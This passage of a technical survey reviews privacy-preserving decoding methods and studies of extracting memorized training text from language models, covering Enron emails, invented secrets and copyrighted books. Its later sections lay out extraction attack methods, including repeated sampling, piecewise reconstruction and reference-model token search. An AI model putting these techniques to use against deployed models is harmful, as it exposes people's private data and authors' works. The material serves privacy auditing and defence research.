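ε = ln[(1 + (V − 1)λ) / (1 − λ)]

This covers memorized training text, whereas clipping a trained model's logits does so only if the clip range is narrow. The drawback is that the formula allows for the worst possible model, one that is certain of a token when a given example is in its training data and rules that token out when the example is absent.

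With the paper's vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and λ = 0.2, ε is about 10.5 per token. A single token therefore exceeds a privacy budget of 10, even though four in five tokens are picked at random from the vocabulary. For ε to be 1 per token, the sampler could draw from the model for only about one token in 87,000.

Majmudar and colleagues tested a model that fills in masked words, with about 2 billion parameters, on 125,000 of its training examples. They measured its perplexity on the masked words, where higher is worse. At an average ε of 60 per example, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without mixing, and they call the model unusable at 50. The damage was moderate to negligible from about 65 upwards, so they conclude that reasonable privacy is possible with little loss of performance. But an ε of 65 allows one example to change a probability by a factor of about 10²⁸. Their formula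 also implies that these totals cover only about five predicted tokens per example. A 100-token answer at λ = 0.7 would have an ε of about 1,280.

The method adds almost no computation and gives a provable privacy bound. However, the bound shows that using uniform noise alone to guarantee privacy greatly reduces text quality.

### Clipping only what the private text changes

InvisibleInk, a method by Vinod and colleagues, generates synthetic documents that resemble a set of private ones, such as hospital discharge notes. Each private document counts as one record. Most of what a language model computes at each step reflects general knowledge of language, which doesn't need protection, so InvisibleInk uses its privacy budget only on what the private text adds.

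To produce a token, the algorithm runs the model once without any private text to get the public logits, then B more times, each with a different private document in the prompt. It subtracts the public logits from each document's logits, clips the differences to between −C and C, and averages them over the B documents. It adds this average to the public logits to get the final logits, divides those by the temperature, and samples. Replacing one document with an empty text changes each final logit by at most C/B.

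Averaging over more documents lets the algorithm clip less under the same privacy budget. For a 500-token text at T = 1, with ε = 10 and δ = one in a million, each document may move a logit by at most about 0.074. With 3 documents per text, the algorithm must clip the differences at about ±0.22, which removes much of what they could contribute. With 15, it can clip at about ±1.1, which leaves most of the differences intact.

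InvisibleInk also avoids the problem that top-k sampling breaks the guarantee. It chooses the candidate tokens from the public logits alone, so no private document can add a token to the list or remove one. Since a private document can raise a token's score slightly, the algorithm lowers the cut-off by 2C/B, which adds about ten tokens. This truncation adds no privacy loss and improves quality substantially. With 7 documents per text and ε = 10, it raised the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble real ones, from 65 to 72.

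| Private documents per text | Model runs per token | MAUVE at ε = 1 | MAUVE at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| 31 | 32 | 69.2 | 75.0 |

These scores are for medical notes and a small model, TinyLlama, which scored 68.6 without any private notes. At ε = 1, the private notes brought no measurable benefit with 7 documents, and the gain with 31 was within the margin of error. They helped at ε = 10, but that is a weak privacy guarantee. Still, the method is a clear advance on its predecessor, which clips the full logits and needed 127 documents per text to score 70.1 at ε = 10.

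The privacy budget covers all 1,000 synthetic notes together, because each private note contributes to only one of them. If an assistant retrieved the same record for many users' questions, the privacy losses would add up. The operator must also be trustworthy, since the algorithm needs the raw documents and the model's logits. Vinod and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned in training.

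### Noise matched to disagreement in an ensemble

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses a different definition of privacy, PAC privacy, which limits how much the output helps an attacker guess a secret drawn from a known probability distribution. The privacy budget is a limit on mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret, measured in nats. Differential privacy is a stronger guarantee because it holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, while PAC privacy holds on average over the assumed distribution.

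In one experiment, researchers form 128 overlapping subsets of 2,064 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles, with each document in exactly 64 subsets. For each subset, they fine-tune a version of GPT-2 by training a small set of extra weights on top of the public model. They then pick one version at random as the real one and keep their choice secret. An attacker who knows all the documents and all 128 versions has a 50% chance of guessing whether the real one was trained on a given document.

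To produce a token, the algorithm takes the public model's 200 most likely tokens and has each of the 128 versions vote for one. If they all agree, it outputs that token without adding noise, because the token reveals nothing about which version is real. If they disagree, it adds Gaussian noise to the real version's vote, scaled to the disagreement, and outputs whichever voted-for token then has the highest value. It also tracks what an attacker could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise accordingly.

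Ordinary decoding randomness contributes no privacy here. When the algorithm samples instead of taking each version's top token, it uses the same random numbers for all 128 versions so that similar versions pick the same token. The proof treats those numbers as public, so only the calibrated noise counts towards the bound.

The smallest budget they tested is 2⁻³² nats per token, or about 0.00023 nats for a million tokens. An attacker's chance of guessing membership correctly is at most

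1/2 + √(I/2)

where I is the total in nats. With I = 0.00023 this gives the paper's figure of 51.08%, hardly better than a coin toss.

The private system lost little quality. With sampling, it predicted the next token correctly 30.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the public model and 31.5% for a version fine-tuned on all the articles, so it kept 84% of the gain from fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, it kept 74%. Generation took five times as long as with one model, and the system requires training 128 versions first.

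This looks almost too good, partly because the bound leaves out what the set of candidates itself can reveal. When each version voted for its top choice, all 128 agreed at 83% of positions. At the others there were usually two candidates, and at the smallest budget the noise is so large compared with a vote that the algorithm chooses between them almost at random. But the candidates come from all the versions, which together trained on every document, and the proof assumes that the attacker already knows the candidates.

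In one experiment, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret token and made exactly the 64 versions whose data included it vote for it. At a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the system output the secret about half the time, whether or not the real version had trained on it. Someone who sees the secret can't tell whether the real version had trained on it, but they have still seen it. If the secret is a phone number, that exposure is the harm that matters, and asking a second time would raise the chance of it to roughly three in four. According to the paper, a service that must keep content from appearing needs a separate mechanism.

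The paper also compares its system with PMixED, an earlier method with a differential privacy guarantee that moves the output of a private ensemble towards that of a public model. At settings that give the same bound on membership guessing, the new system kept 98% of its possible gain from private data at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million, because it must divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens. However, the test used ensembles of up to 32 models, while PMixED's designers used 80, and a larger ensemble might have improved PMixED's results.

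### Why a privately trained model can use any temperature

All the mechanisms so far act during generation, so their privacy loss grows with the amount of text. Differential privacy can instead be applied during training. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can contribute to a weight update, then adds noise to the update. If the noise is calibrated correctly, the trained weights themselves satisfy the privacy guarantee.

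The same ε and δ hold for anything later done with the weights, a rule called post-processing. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer to a prompt falls in a given set exactly when its weights fall in a corresponding set, and the guarantee already limits how much one training example can change the probability of that set of weights. If the decoder is random, the same argument works for each sequence of random numbers it might draw, because those numbers don't depend on the training data.

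A privately trained model therefore keeps its guarantee at a temperature of 0 or 2, with top-k or top-p sampling, after a million samples, and even if the operator publishes the logits or the weights. The operator can tune the decoding settings for text quality alone, as long as the tuning doesn't use the private data again. In a test of synthetic medical notes written without any private references, where decoding settings also couldn't affect privacy, Vinod and colleagues got the best text at a temperature of about 1.1 and k of about 100.

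When privacy depends on the sampler, changing the sampling settings can remove it. In Utpala and colleagues' experiments with Flan-T5 at a temperature of 1.75, restricting sampling to the top 40 tokens voided the formal privacy guarantee. It raised the sentiment score on film reviews from 0.40 to 0.67, but also raised the author-identification score from 0.05 to 0.23.

Private training protects only the data used in the private stage, so a model fine-tuned privately can still reveal text from its non-private pre-training, and text in the prompt has no protection. The guarantee is also per record. If the same secret appears in ten training examples, an ε of 2 per example becomes about 20 for the secret. Private training also defends against an attacker who has the weights, which Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani consider more protection than necessary for a service that reveals only its outputs.

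### The cost in factual accuracy

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how private training affects the factual accuracy of a model's output. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data, then had it write articles from their titles. An automatic checker split each result into claims and compared them with the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims it judged correct.

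| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The drops from ordinary to private fine-tuning are statistically significant except for ε = 16 on the AI articles. Ordinary fine-tuning had added only 4 to 5 points, and private training lost most of that gain. On the AI articles at ε = 8, it lost all of it. Human annotators checked 30 pairs of AI articles. Among those the automatic checker had rated more accurate, they found support in the source for 54% of claims without private training and 32% with it at ε = 16.

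Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start (ε = 2), scored lower than the non-private Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on every set of articles. On the science articles, it scored 39.5%, against 50.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. It did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles. None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 had different training data, and Gemma 2, which had the same data mix, is twice as large as VaultGemma.

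This drawback comes partly from the protection itself, because a model that barely learns from any one example will also miss facts that appear only a few times. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on the original small GPT-2 with made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without private training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none even at that rate. A privately trained model would be just as unlikely to learn a phone number that appears once.

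The models made up facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn. Private training spread their probabilities over more tokens, much as a higher temperature does. Lowering the temperature doesn't reverse the effect, because private training also changed the order of the tokens on articles that were new to the model, and temperature never changes which token ranks first. All the articles in these tests were sampled at a temperature of only 0.3.

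## How much does sampling reduce the extraction of memorized text?

Intuitively, sampling should make memorized text harder to extract, because the model continues from whatever token it picks, and one wrong token can lead it away from the original for good. A long passage gives sampling many chances to pick a wrong token.

On a single try, sampling usually extracts less memorized text than greedy decoding. The reduction is much smaller for text that appears many times in the training data, and repeated sampling soon extracts more than greedy decoding can.

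### A direct test with top-p sampling

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) expected top-p sampling to reduce memorization because it can select tokens outside the memorized sequence. To know how often each text appeared in the training data, they took about 500,000 web texts from a collection without duplicates and added copies of some, so that 280 texts appeared twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times. They then fine-tuned two small GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, for one pass over the data. They gave each model the first 150 tokens of each copied text and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly.

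With greedy decoding, the smaller model reproduced 40% of the copied texts and the larger one 43%. The table shows the smaller model's results with top-p sampling.

| Copies in the training data | Reproduced at p = 0.2 | Reproduced at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 69% | 37% |
| 25 | 97% | 78% |

More randomness cut the extraction rate by more than half for texts with 15 copies, but by only a fifth for texts with 25. In the larger model, the rate for texts with 25 copies fell from 93% to 84%.

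Borec and colleagues attribute this to peaked distributions. After enough repetitions, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the memorized token. If that token has a probability of 0.8 or more, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 removes every other candidate, so the result matches greedy decoding. Sampling can change the output only at positions where the probability is more spread out. It therefore reduces extraction most for partly memorized texts, which were already harder to extract.

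The test didn't go above p = 0.8, and unrestricted sampling would probably have reduced the rates further. That setting is close to the 0.81 that Ippolito and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT in 2023. The test also counted only exact copies, and Borec and colleagues found that when the models didn't reproduce a text verbatim, they could still produce text that echoed it.

### Computing the extraction probability

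A yes-or-no test on one continuation can't distinguish a text that would have appeared on the second try from one that would never appear. The (n, p)-discoverable extraction of Hayes and colleagues can. For a text to appear at least once with probability p, the number of samples n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

so everything depends on p_z, the chance that one sample reproduces the suffix.

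An auditor who already has the text can calculate p_z without drawing any samples. They feed the prefix and suffix through the network together, and at each position the network outputs logits for the next token. The auditor applies the decoding settings to those logits, for instance by removing all but the top 40 tokens and rescaling the rest, and reads off the probability of the token that really comes next in the text. The product of these probabilities over the suffix is p_z:

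p_z = P(z₁ | prefix) × P(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × P(z_L | prefix, z₁, …, z_(L−1))

The same pass also gives p_z for any other temperature, k or split between prefix and suffix, because only the arithmetic after the logits changes. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's privacy-auditing software, points out that under greedy decoding every factor is either 1 or 0, so p_z is too.

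An attacker who doesn't know the suffix can't do this calculation and has to sample. Generating the suffix this way takes 1/p_z tries on average.

### A text that greedy decoding misses

In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the open model Pythia 12B is given the first 50 tokens of a training text and tested on whether it produces the next 50. The correct token is the model's top choice for the first 36 of these, but only its second choice for the 37th. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so it gets the 37th token wrong, and the rest of its output drifts further from the original. If the 37th token is correct, however, every remaining correct token is the model's top choice again.

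Greedy decoding therefore never reproduces this text, while top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1 reproduces it 16.2% of the time. In 14 tries, the chance of sampling it at least once is 90%.

Another of their examples is a Wikipedia article about the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori. Greedy decoding gives 1984 as the year he competed in the Summer Olympics, but the training text has 1988. Sampling reproduces the training text, including the correct year, 9% of the time.

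### Ten thousand Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues calculated p_z for 10,000 messages from the Enron collection to see how common such cases are. The collection contains the published emails of a bankrupt energy company and was part of the Pythia models' training data. The calculations again used 50-token prefixes and suffixes, with k = 40 and T = 1.

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extracted by sampling, at most |
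|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column shows how many emails an attacker could eventually extract with a practically unlimited number of queries. This share has a ceiling because top-k sampling gives most suffixes a probability of exactly zero. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes contain at least one token outside the top 40 at its position. The truncation, rather than the randomness, protects those emails from this attack however often the attacker tries. With unrestricted sampling at T = 1, every suffix has some chance of appearing, though usually a tiny one. About 250 of the emails would then almost certainly appear within 100 tries, nearly twice as many as greedy decoding extracts.

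With so many tries, a model might produce some texts by luck rather than memorization. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails that Pythia had not trained on, from a collection made for testing spam filters. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 queries per email, the model produced 0.3% of the unseen suffixes, compared with 4.4% of the Enron ones. At p = 0.1, the rate for unseen emails stayed practically zero up to 50,000 queries. The two collections contain different kinds of email, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorization.

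Tests with greedy decoding can also misrank models by how much they leak. Pythia 1B leaked more Enron emails than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling at every number of queries tested.

### When the attacker has only a few queries

Sampling protects against an attacker who can make only a few queries. For Pythia 2.8B, the sampled rate reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 queries per email at p = 0.5, and more than 169 at p = 0.999. With fewer than ten queries and a high p, the sampled rate is close to zero. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the greedy rates developers publish may overstate how much memorized text ordinary users encounter.

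These thresholds describe the same emails, the about 1.3% that have at least a 4% chance of appearing in a single try (p_z). A text with a p_z of 4% has a 50% chance of appearing within 17 tries and a 99.9% chance within 169. The number of queries needed to match greedy decoding therefore depends on how certain of success the attacker wants to be. For a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), about three queries are enough.

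Sampling overtakes greedy decoding after fewer queries in larger models. At p = 0.9, this takes 150 queries for Pythia 1B and 40 for Pythia 12B.

Melis and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia 12B. A single output contained the target for 4.9% of emails with greedy decoding and 2.0% with top-k sampling, so sampling cut leakage on the first try by more than half. But they calculated that 6.8% of the emails had a p_z above 1%, which gives each of those at least a 63% chance of appearing within 100 tries. Their greedy rate for exact matches was 4.5%, higher than the 3.07% that Hayes and colleagues found for the same model. Melis and colleagues caution that they couldn't reproduce the earlier selection of emails exactly, so these percentages depend on how researchers choose and clean the texts.

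A limit on queries also protects less against an attacker who doesn't need a particular text. At a success rate of 2%, one query for each of 10,000 emails extracts about 200 of them.

### How temperature changes the odds

Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token text so well that, at temperature T = 1, each correct token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01. Temperature raises the odds of the correct token to the power 1/T, so they fall from 99 to 1 at T = 1 to √99, or about 9.95 to 1, at T = 2.

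| Temperature | Probability of each right token | p_z for 50 tokens | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.955 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 120 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes copies of memorized text about 70 times rarer, but 120 queries are easy to send.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of alternative tokens, and how the remaining 1% is spread among them matters a lot. The next table compares the case of a single alternative with the opposite extreme, in which 31,999 other tokens share the 1% equally.

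| How the other 1% is spread | p_z at T = 1 | p_z at T = 1.5 | p_z at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 31,999 equal alternatives | 0.61 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 31,999 equal alternatives, with top-k at 40 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

In the second row, a higher temperature slightly raises the probability of each unlikely token, and together they become far more likely than the memorized token. At T = 2, the memorized token has only about a 5% chance at each step. No attacker could extract the text this way, but the model would also be unusable, because it would pick a random token from the vocabulary about 95% of the time. Top-k sampling makes the output readable again by removing nearly all the unlikely tokens, but this also makes the memorized text extractable again. Real distributions lie between these extremes.

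So far, a higher temperature has always lowered p_z, because the right token was always the model's top choice. The appendix to *Surprise Masking* gives a formula that covers the other cases as well. If p(w) is the probability of a text w at T = 1, then its probability q_T(w) at temperature T satisfies

ln q_T(w) = (1/T) × ln p(w) − Σ ln Z_T

where the sum runs over the steps of the text and, at each step,

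Z_T = Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

adds up the adjusted weights of all tokens u in the vocabulary. Raising the temperature has two opposing effects. The logarithm of p(w) is negative, so dividing it by a larger T brings it closer to zero, which makes the text more likely. But Z_T also grows, which makes the text less likely. Either effect can be the stronger one, so nobody can work out p_z at a new temperature from its value at the old one.

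In another hypothetical 50-token text, the model chooses between the correct token and one alternative at each position. The correct token has a probability of 0.999 at 49 positions. At the remaining position, the alternative has a probability of 0.99 and the correct token has only 0.01, much like the second-ranked token in Hayes and colleagues' example.

| Temperature | p_z |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 |
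| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0095 |
| 1.5 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.0017 |

Here, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 nearly triples the chance of a copy, because it makes the one unlikely token much easier to draw and only moderately lowers the combined probability of the other 49. At T = 3, the loss on the 49 outweighs the gain on the unlikely token.

The Enron results show a similar pattern for top-k. With one query at p = 0.1, sampling from the top two tokens extracts about 1.5% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, slightly more than greedy decoding, while k = 40 and k = 80 extract less than greedy decoding. After enough queries, the larger values of k extract more. With more randomness, well-memorized texts take more queries to extract, but it becomes possible to extract others.

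### Some texts are much easier to extract than others

In the main experiment of *Surprise Masking*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on programming conversations that contained 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and recovery passwords. Each value appeared in 100 conversations. The attacker received roughly the first three-quarters of a value and sampled the rest from the model at T = 1 without truncation. The attack succeeded if the sample closely matched the hidden part.

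| Tries per value | Extracted after ordinary fine-tuning | Extracted after fine-tuning with the strongest masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 49.3% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| 128 | 66.3% | 2.5% |

Eight tries extracted 49% of the values. If every value had the same 24.7% chance on each try, eight tries would have extracted about 90%, so some values came out almost at once and others hardly ever did. After 128 tries, the attacker had about 95% of the folder paths, 87% of the account numbers and 75% of the recovery passwords, but only 9% of the usernames.

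The right-hand column shows the paper's proposed defence. A public model scores the data before training, and training then skips predicting any passage to which that model gives a low probability. A random password would get a low probability, so the new model gets almost no direct training on it. With this defence, repeated sampling gained the attacker very little. The defence has no formal guarantee, but it reduces what the model learns, whereas sampling only affects how often the model reproduces what it has learned.

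In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) also argue for calculating a probability for each text instead of relying on averages. They tested models from the Llama and OPT families on 50-token passages and four-token names, and counted a text as leaked after X tries if its p_z was above 1/X. Random decoding methods began to leak more texts than greedy decoding after 3 to 81 tries, and after about 20 or fewer in all but one case. At 30 tries per text, the greedy rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

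They also found that larger models and longer prefixes make extraction easier on average, but that between 30% and 42% of the texts were easier to extract with a smaller model or a shorter prefix. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, completed a news report about Germany's foreign minister with the name Heiko Maas 46% of the time. A low average extraction rate or a small model is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's data is safe.

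### Near misses

Tiwari and Suh compared the probability of each exact name with the combined probability of all versions with one or two wrong tokens. With top-k sampling at k = 5, the inexact versions were no more likely than the exact one for 85% to 95% of names. Their explanation is that a model rarely returns to the original after a wrong token, because it bases each later token on the mistake. This derailment does occur, at least for names, though both probabilities may be zero in some of these cases because k = 5 rules out so many tokens. With unrestricted sampling, versions with one wrong token were more likely than the exact name for at least 36% of names in one dataset and 52% in the other.

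The position of the mistake matters too. The last token of a name was on average five to ten times as likely as the first, so a model that starts a name correctly will often finish it. In the 50-token passages, the last token was only about 10% more likely than the first.

An inexact copy of training text can still reveal the information that matters. One training text misspelled the name of the Spanish politician Mariano Rajoy as "Rahoy". Top-k sampling never produced the misspelling but gave the correct name 97% of the time, so a test for exact copies would find no leak.

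*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) measures how close a model is to copying a text exactly. It counts the tokens in an n-token suffix that are not the model's top choice and calls this number k (unrelated to the k in top-k). When k = 0, greedy decoding produces the whole suffix. Hayes and colleagues' 16.2% example has k = 1 and n = 50, so greedy decoding would produce the whole suffix if one token were corrected.

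About 90% of the training texts that Chen and Shokri examined had a k above zero, and they call these partially memorized. But a model can predict many tokens of an ordinary sentence from its general knowledge of the language, so a k above zero doesn't show that it memorized anything. The missing token was often among the model's top five or ten choices, which is more informative than a k above zero.

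Their attack looks for such tokens directly instead of sampling repeatedly. At each step, it compares the target model's probabilities with those of a reference model, such as a smaller one from the same family. It favours tokens to which the target model gives an unusually high probability relative to the reference model, since training on the text could explain the difference. This method extracted some ten-token suffixes in which the target model's top choice was wrong at one or two positions. Greedy decoding misses all such suffixes. Success became rarer as k grew. The attack requires the probabilities of the top 20 or so tokens, which some services no longer provide.

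### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order, over a number of steps. The order can vary between runs, which adds a new kind of randomness. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended (n, p)-discoverable extraction to these models. They hide some tokens anywhere in a training text and measure how likely the model is to restore them all. One pass no longer gives this probability, p_z, so they average over many random patterns.

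They prove that, when blanks are filled in a fixed order, splitting the process into more steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy, provided that seeing more correct tokens never makes the remaining ones harder to restore. This is because the model fills blanks in the same step independently. Suppose two blanks should contain a first name and a surname, and the model gives "Ann Lee" and "Bob Ray" a probability of one half each. If it fills both blanks at once, it produces "Ann Lee" only a quarter of the time, because half of its answers mix the two names. If it fills in the first name and then the surname, it produces "Ann Lee" half the time.

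Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, then fine-tuned both on Enron emails. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 queries. It also includes LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model they fine-tuned the same way.

| Model | Steps | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
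|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1B | One per token | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One in total | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One per token | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | One in total | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | One per token | 179 | 23 |

At equal size, the diffusion model leaked far less than the left-to-right model. Making the diffusion model fill in one token at a time didn't close the gap, so most of the difference probably comes from training. Luo and colleagues suggest that hiding random tokens during training makes it harder for a model to learn long unbroken passages, while left-to-right training matches continuing a prefix. LLaDA-8B leaked about as many email addresses as the much smaller left-to-right model, though it had also seen about 150 times as much training text.

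Operators choose the number of steps for speed and text quality, much as they choose a temperature. For LLaDA-8B, going from a single step to one step per token increased the number of extractable email addresses twentyfold, though what the model had memorized stayed the same.

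## Can long texts still be extracted from models that sample?

The probability of sampling an exact copy of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces a 50-token text about once in 200 samples and a 500-token text practically never.

| Probability of each correct token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
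|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²²⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 10⁻²² |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

A novel can run to 100,000 tokens. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, the chance of sampling the whole novel correctly in a single generation is below 10⁻⁴³, so extracting a whole book from a model that samples seems impossible.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to an attacker who wants the entire text, without errors, in one sample. Suppose the attacker instead collects a 5,000-token text in 100 pieces of 50 tokens. With a probability of 0.99 per token, each piece takes 1.7 tries on average, so the whole text takes about 165 tries instead of 7 × 10²¹. The attacker must be able to recognize each correct piece before moving on to the next. This is easy when the correct piece makes up 61% of the answers, because it is by far the most common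 one, but much harder when it appears once in 1,000 answers.

### Measuring 200 books piece by piece

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of particular books a model can reproduce in pieces. They tested 14 open-weight models using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

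The study scored each book by sliding a 100-token window through it, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each window were the prefix and the last 50 were the suffix. The study then calculated p_z, the chance that a model given the prefix reproduces the suffix in one sample, using top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature T = 1. A suffix counted as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one suffix whose p_z is above a chosen threshold.

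| Model | Book | Coverage at p_z ≥ 1% | At p_z ≥ 10% | At p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B needs at most two samples on average to produce the correct 50 tokens for 43% of *Harry Potter*, so sampling gives that text almost no protection. All three models trained on the collection that contains *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, but almost none of it can be extracted.

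Averages hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books tested. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differ a lot on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

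The length argument also assumes that the probability of each correct token stays the same throughout a text, but it often rises when the prompt contains more of the book. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A model has to get more tokens right to reproduce a longer text, but its chance of error on each token may fall as the text goes on.

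This effect depends on memorization. Longer prefixes extracted only the standard copyright notice from a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from such notices and popular quotations, the most likely of the novel's roughly 62,000 suffixes had about a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of appearing, so luck can't explain a p_z of 0.1%.

Coverage overstates what an attacker could extract, because each character lies in roughly 20 overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes the threshold. The test also gives the attacker the real text of every prefix, so anyone trying to extract the whole book this way would already need about half of it.

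### Generating a whole book from its first words

To see whether a model could continue without that help, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, with its own earlier output as the prompt for each new piece. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling. The only other help was a chapter heading, which the researchers inserted whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

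However, Cooper and colleagues used beam search instead of sampling. Beam search is a deterministic decoding method that keeps several promising continuations at once and outputs the likeliest one it finds. Unlike greedy decoding, which commits to one token at a time, it can keep a second-ranked token if the text after it is very likely. The experiment doesn't show whether sampling would reproduce the book, but anyone who has the weights can choose beam search. Cooper and colleagues call the result an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

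### Copies with a few tokens changed

A reader would hardly notice a missing comma, but a test for exact copies counts it as a complete failure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore add up the probabilities of all the continuations that are close to the original:

near-verbatim probability = Σ P(v | prefix)

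The sum runs over every continuation v within five edits of the 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix 14% of the time. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different version, which has a probability of 15%, and another variant has 7%. With the other near copies the researchers found, the total is at least 72%. An attacker needs about seven tries on average to get the exact wording, but the first try is usually enough if a few changes are acceptable.

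The difference can be much larger. In some cases the exact suffix had a probability of zero while the near copies had a combined probability of over 0.85, so two samples would include at least one near copy about 98% of the time. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *Gatsby* fell below the 0.1% threshold when only exact copies counted but passed it when near copies did too. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

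Those zeros come from top-k truncation, as they did for most of the Enron emails in the previous section. Truncation makes the exact string impossible to generate, but the sampler may still produce the same sentence with different punctuation.

The near-verbatim probability is a good measure of copied prose, since a paragraph is still readable after five edits. But one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, so the measure can overstate the leakage of account numbers or passwords, where every character matters.

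### How beam search bounds the risk

The sum has too many terms to calculate directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling can estimate the sum, but it is slow because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

Cooper and colleagues use a modified beam search instead:

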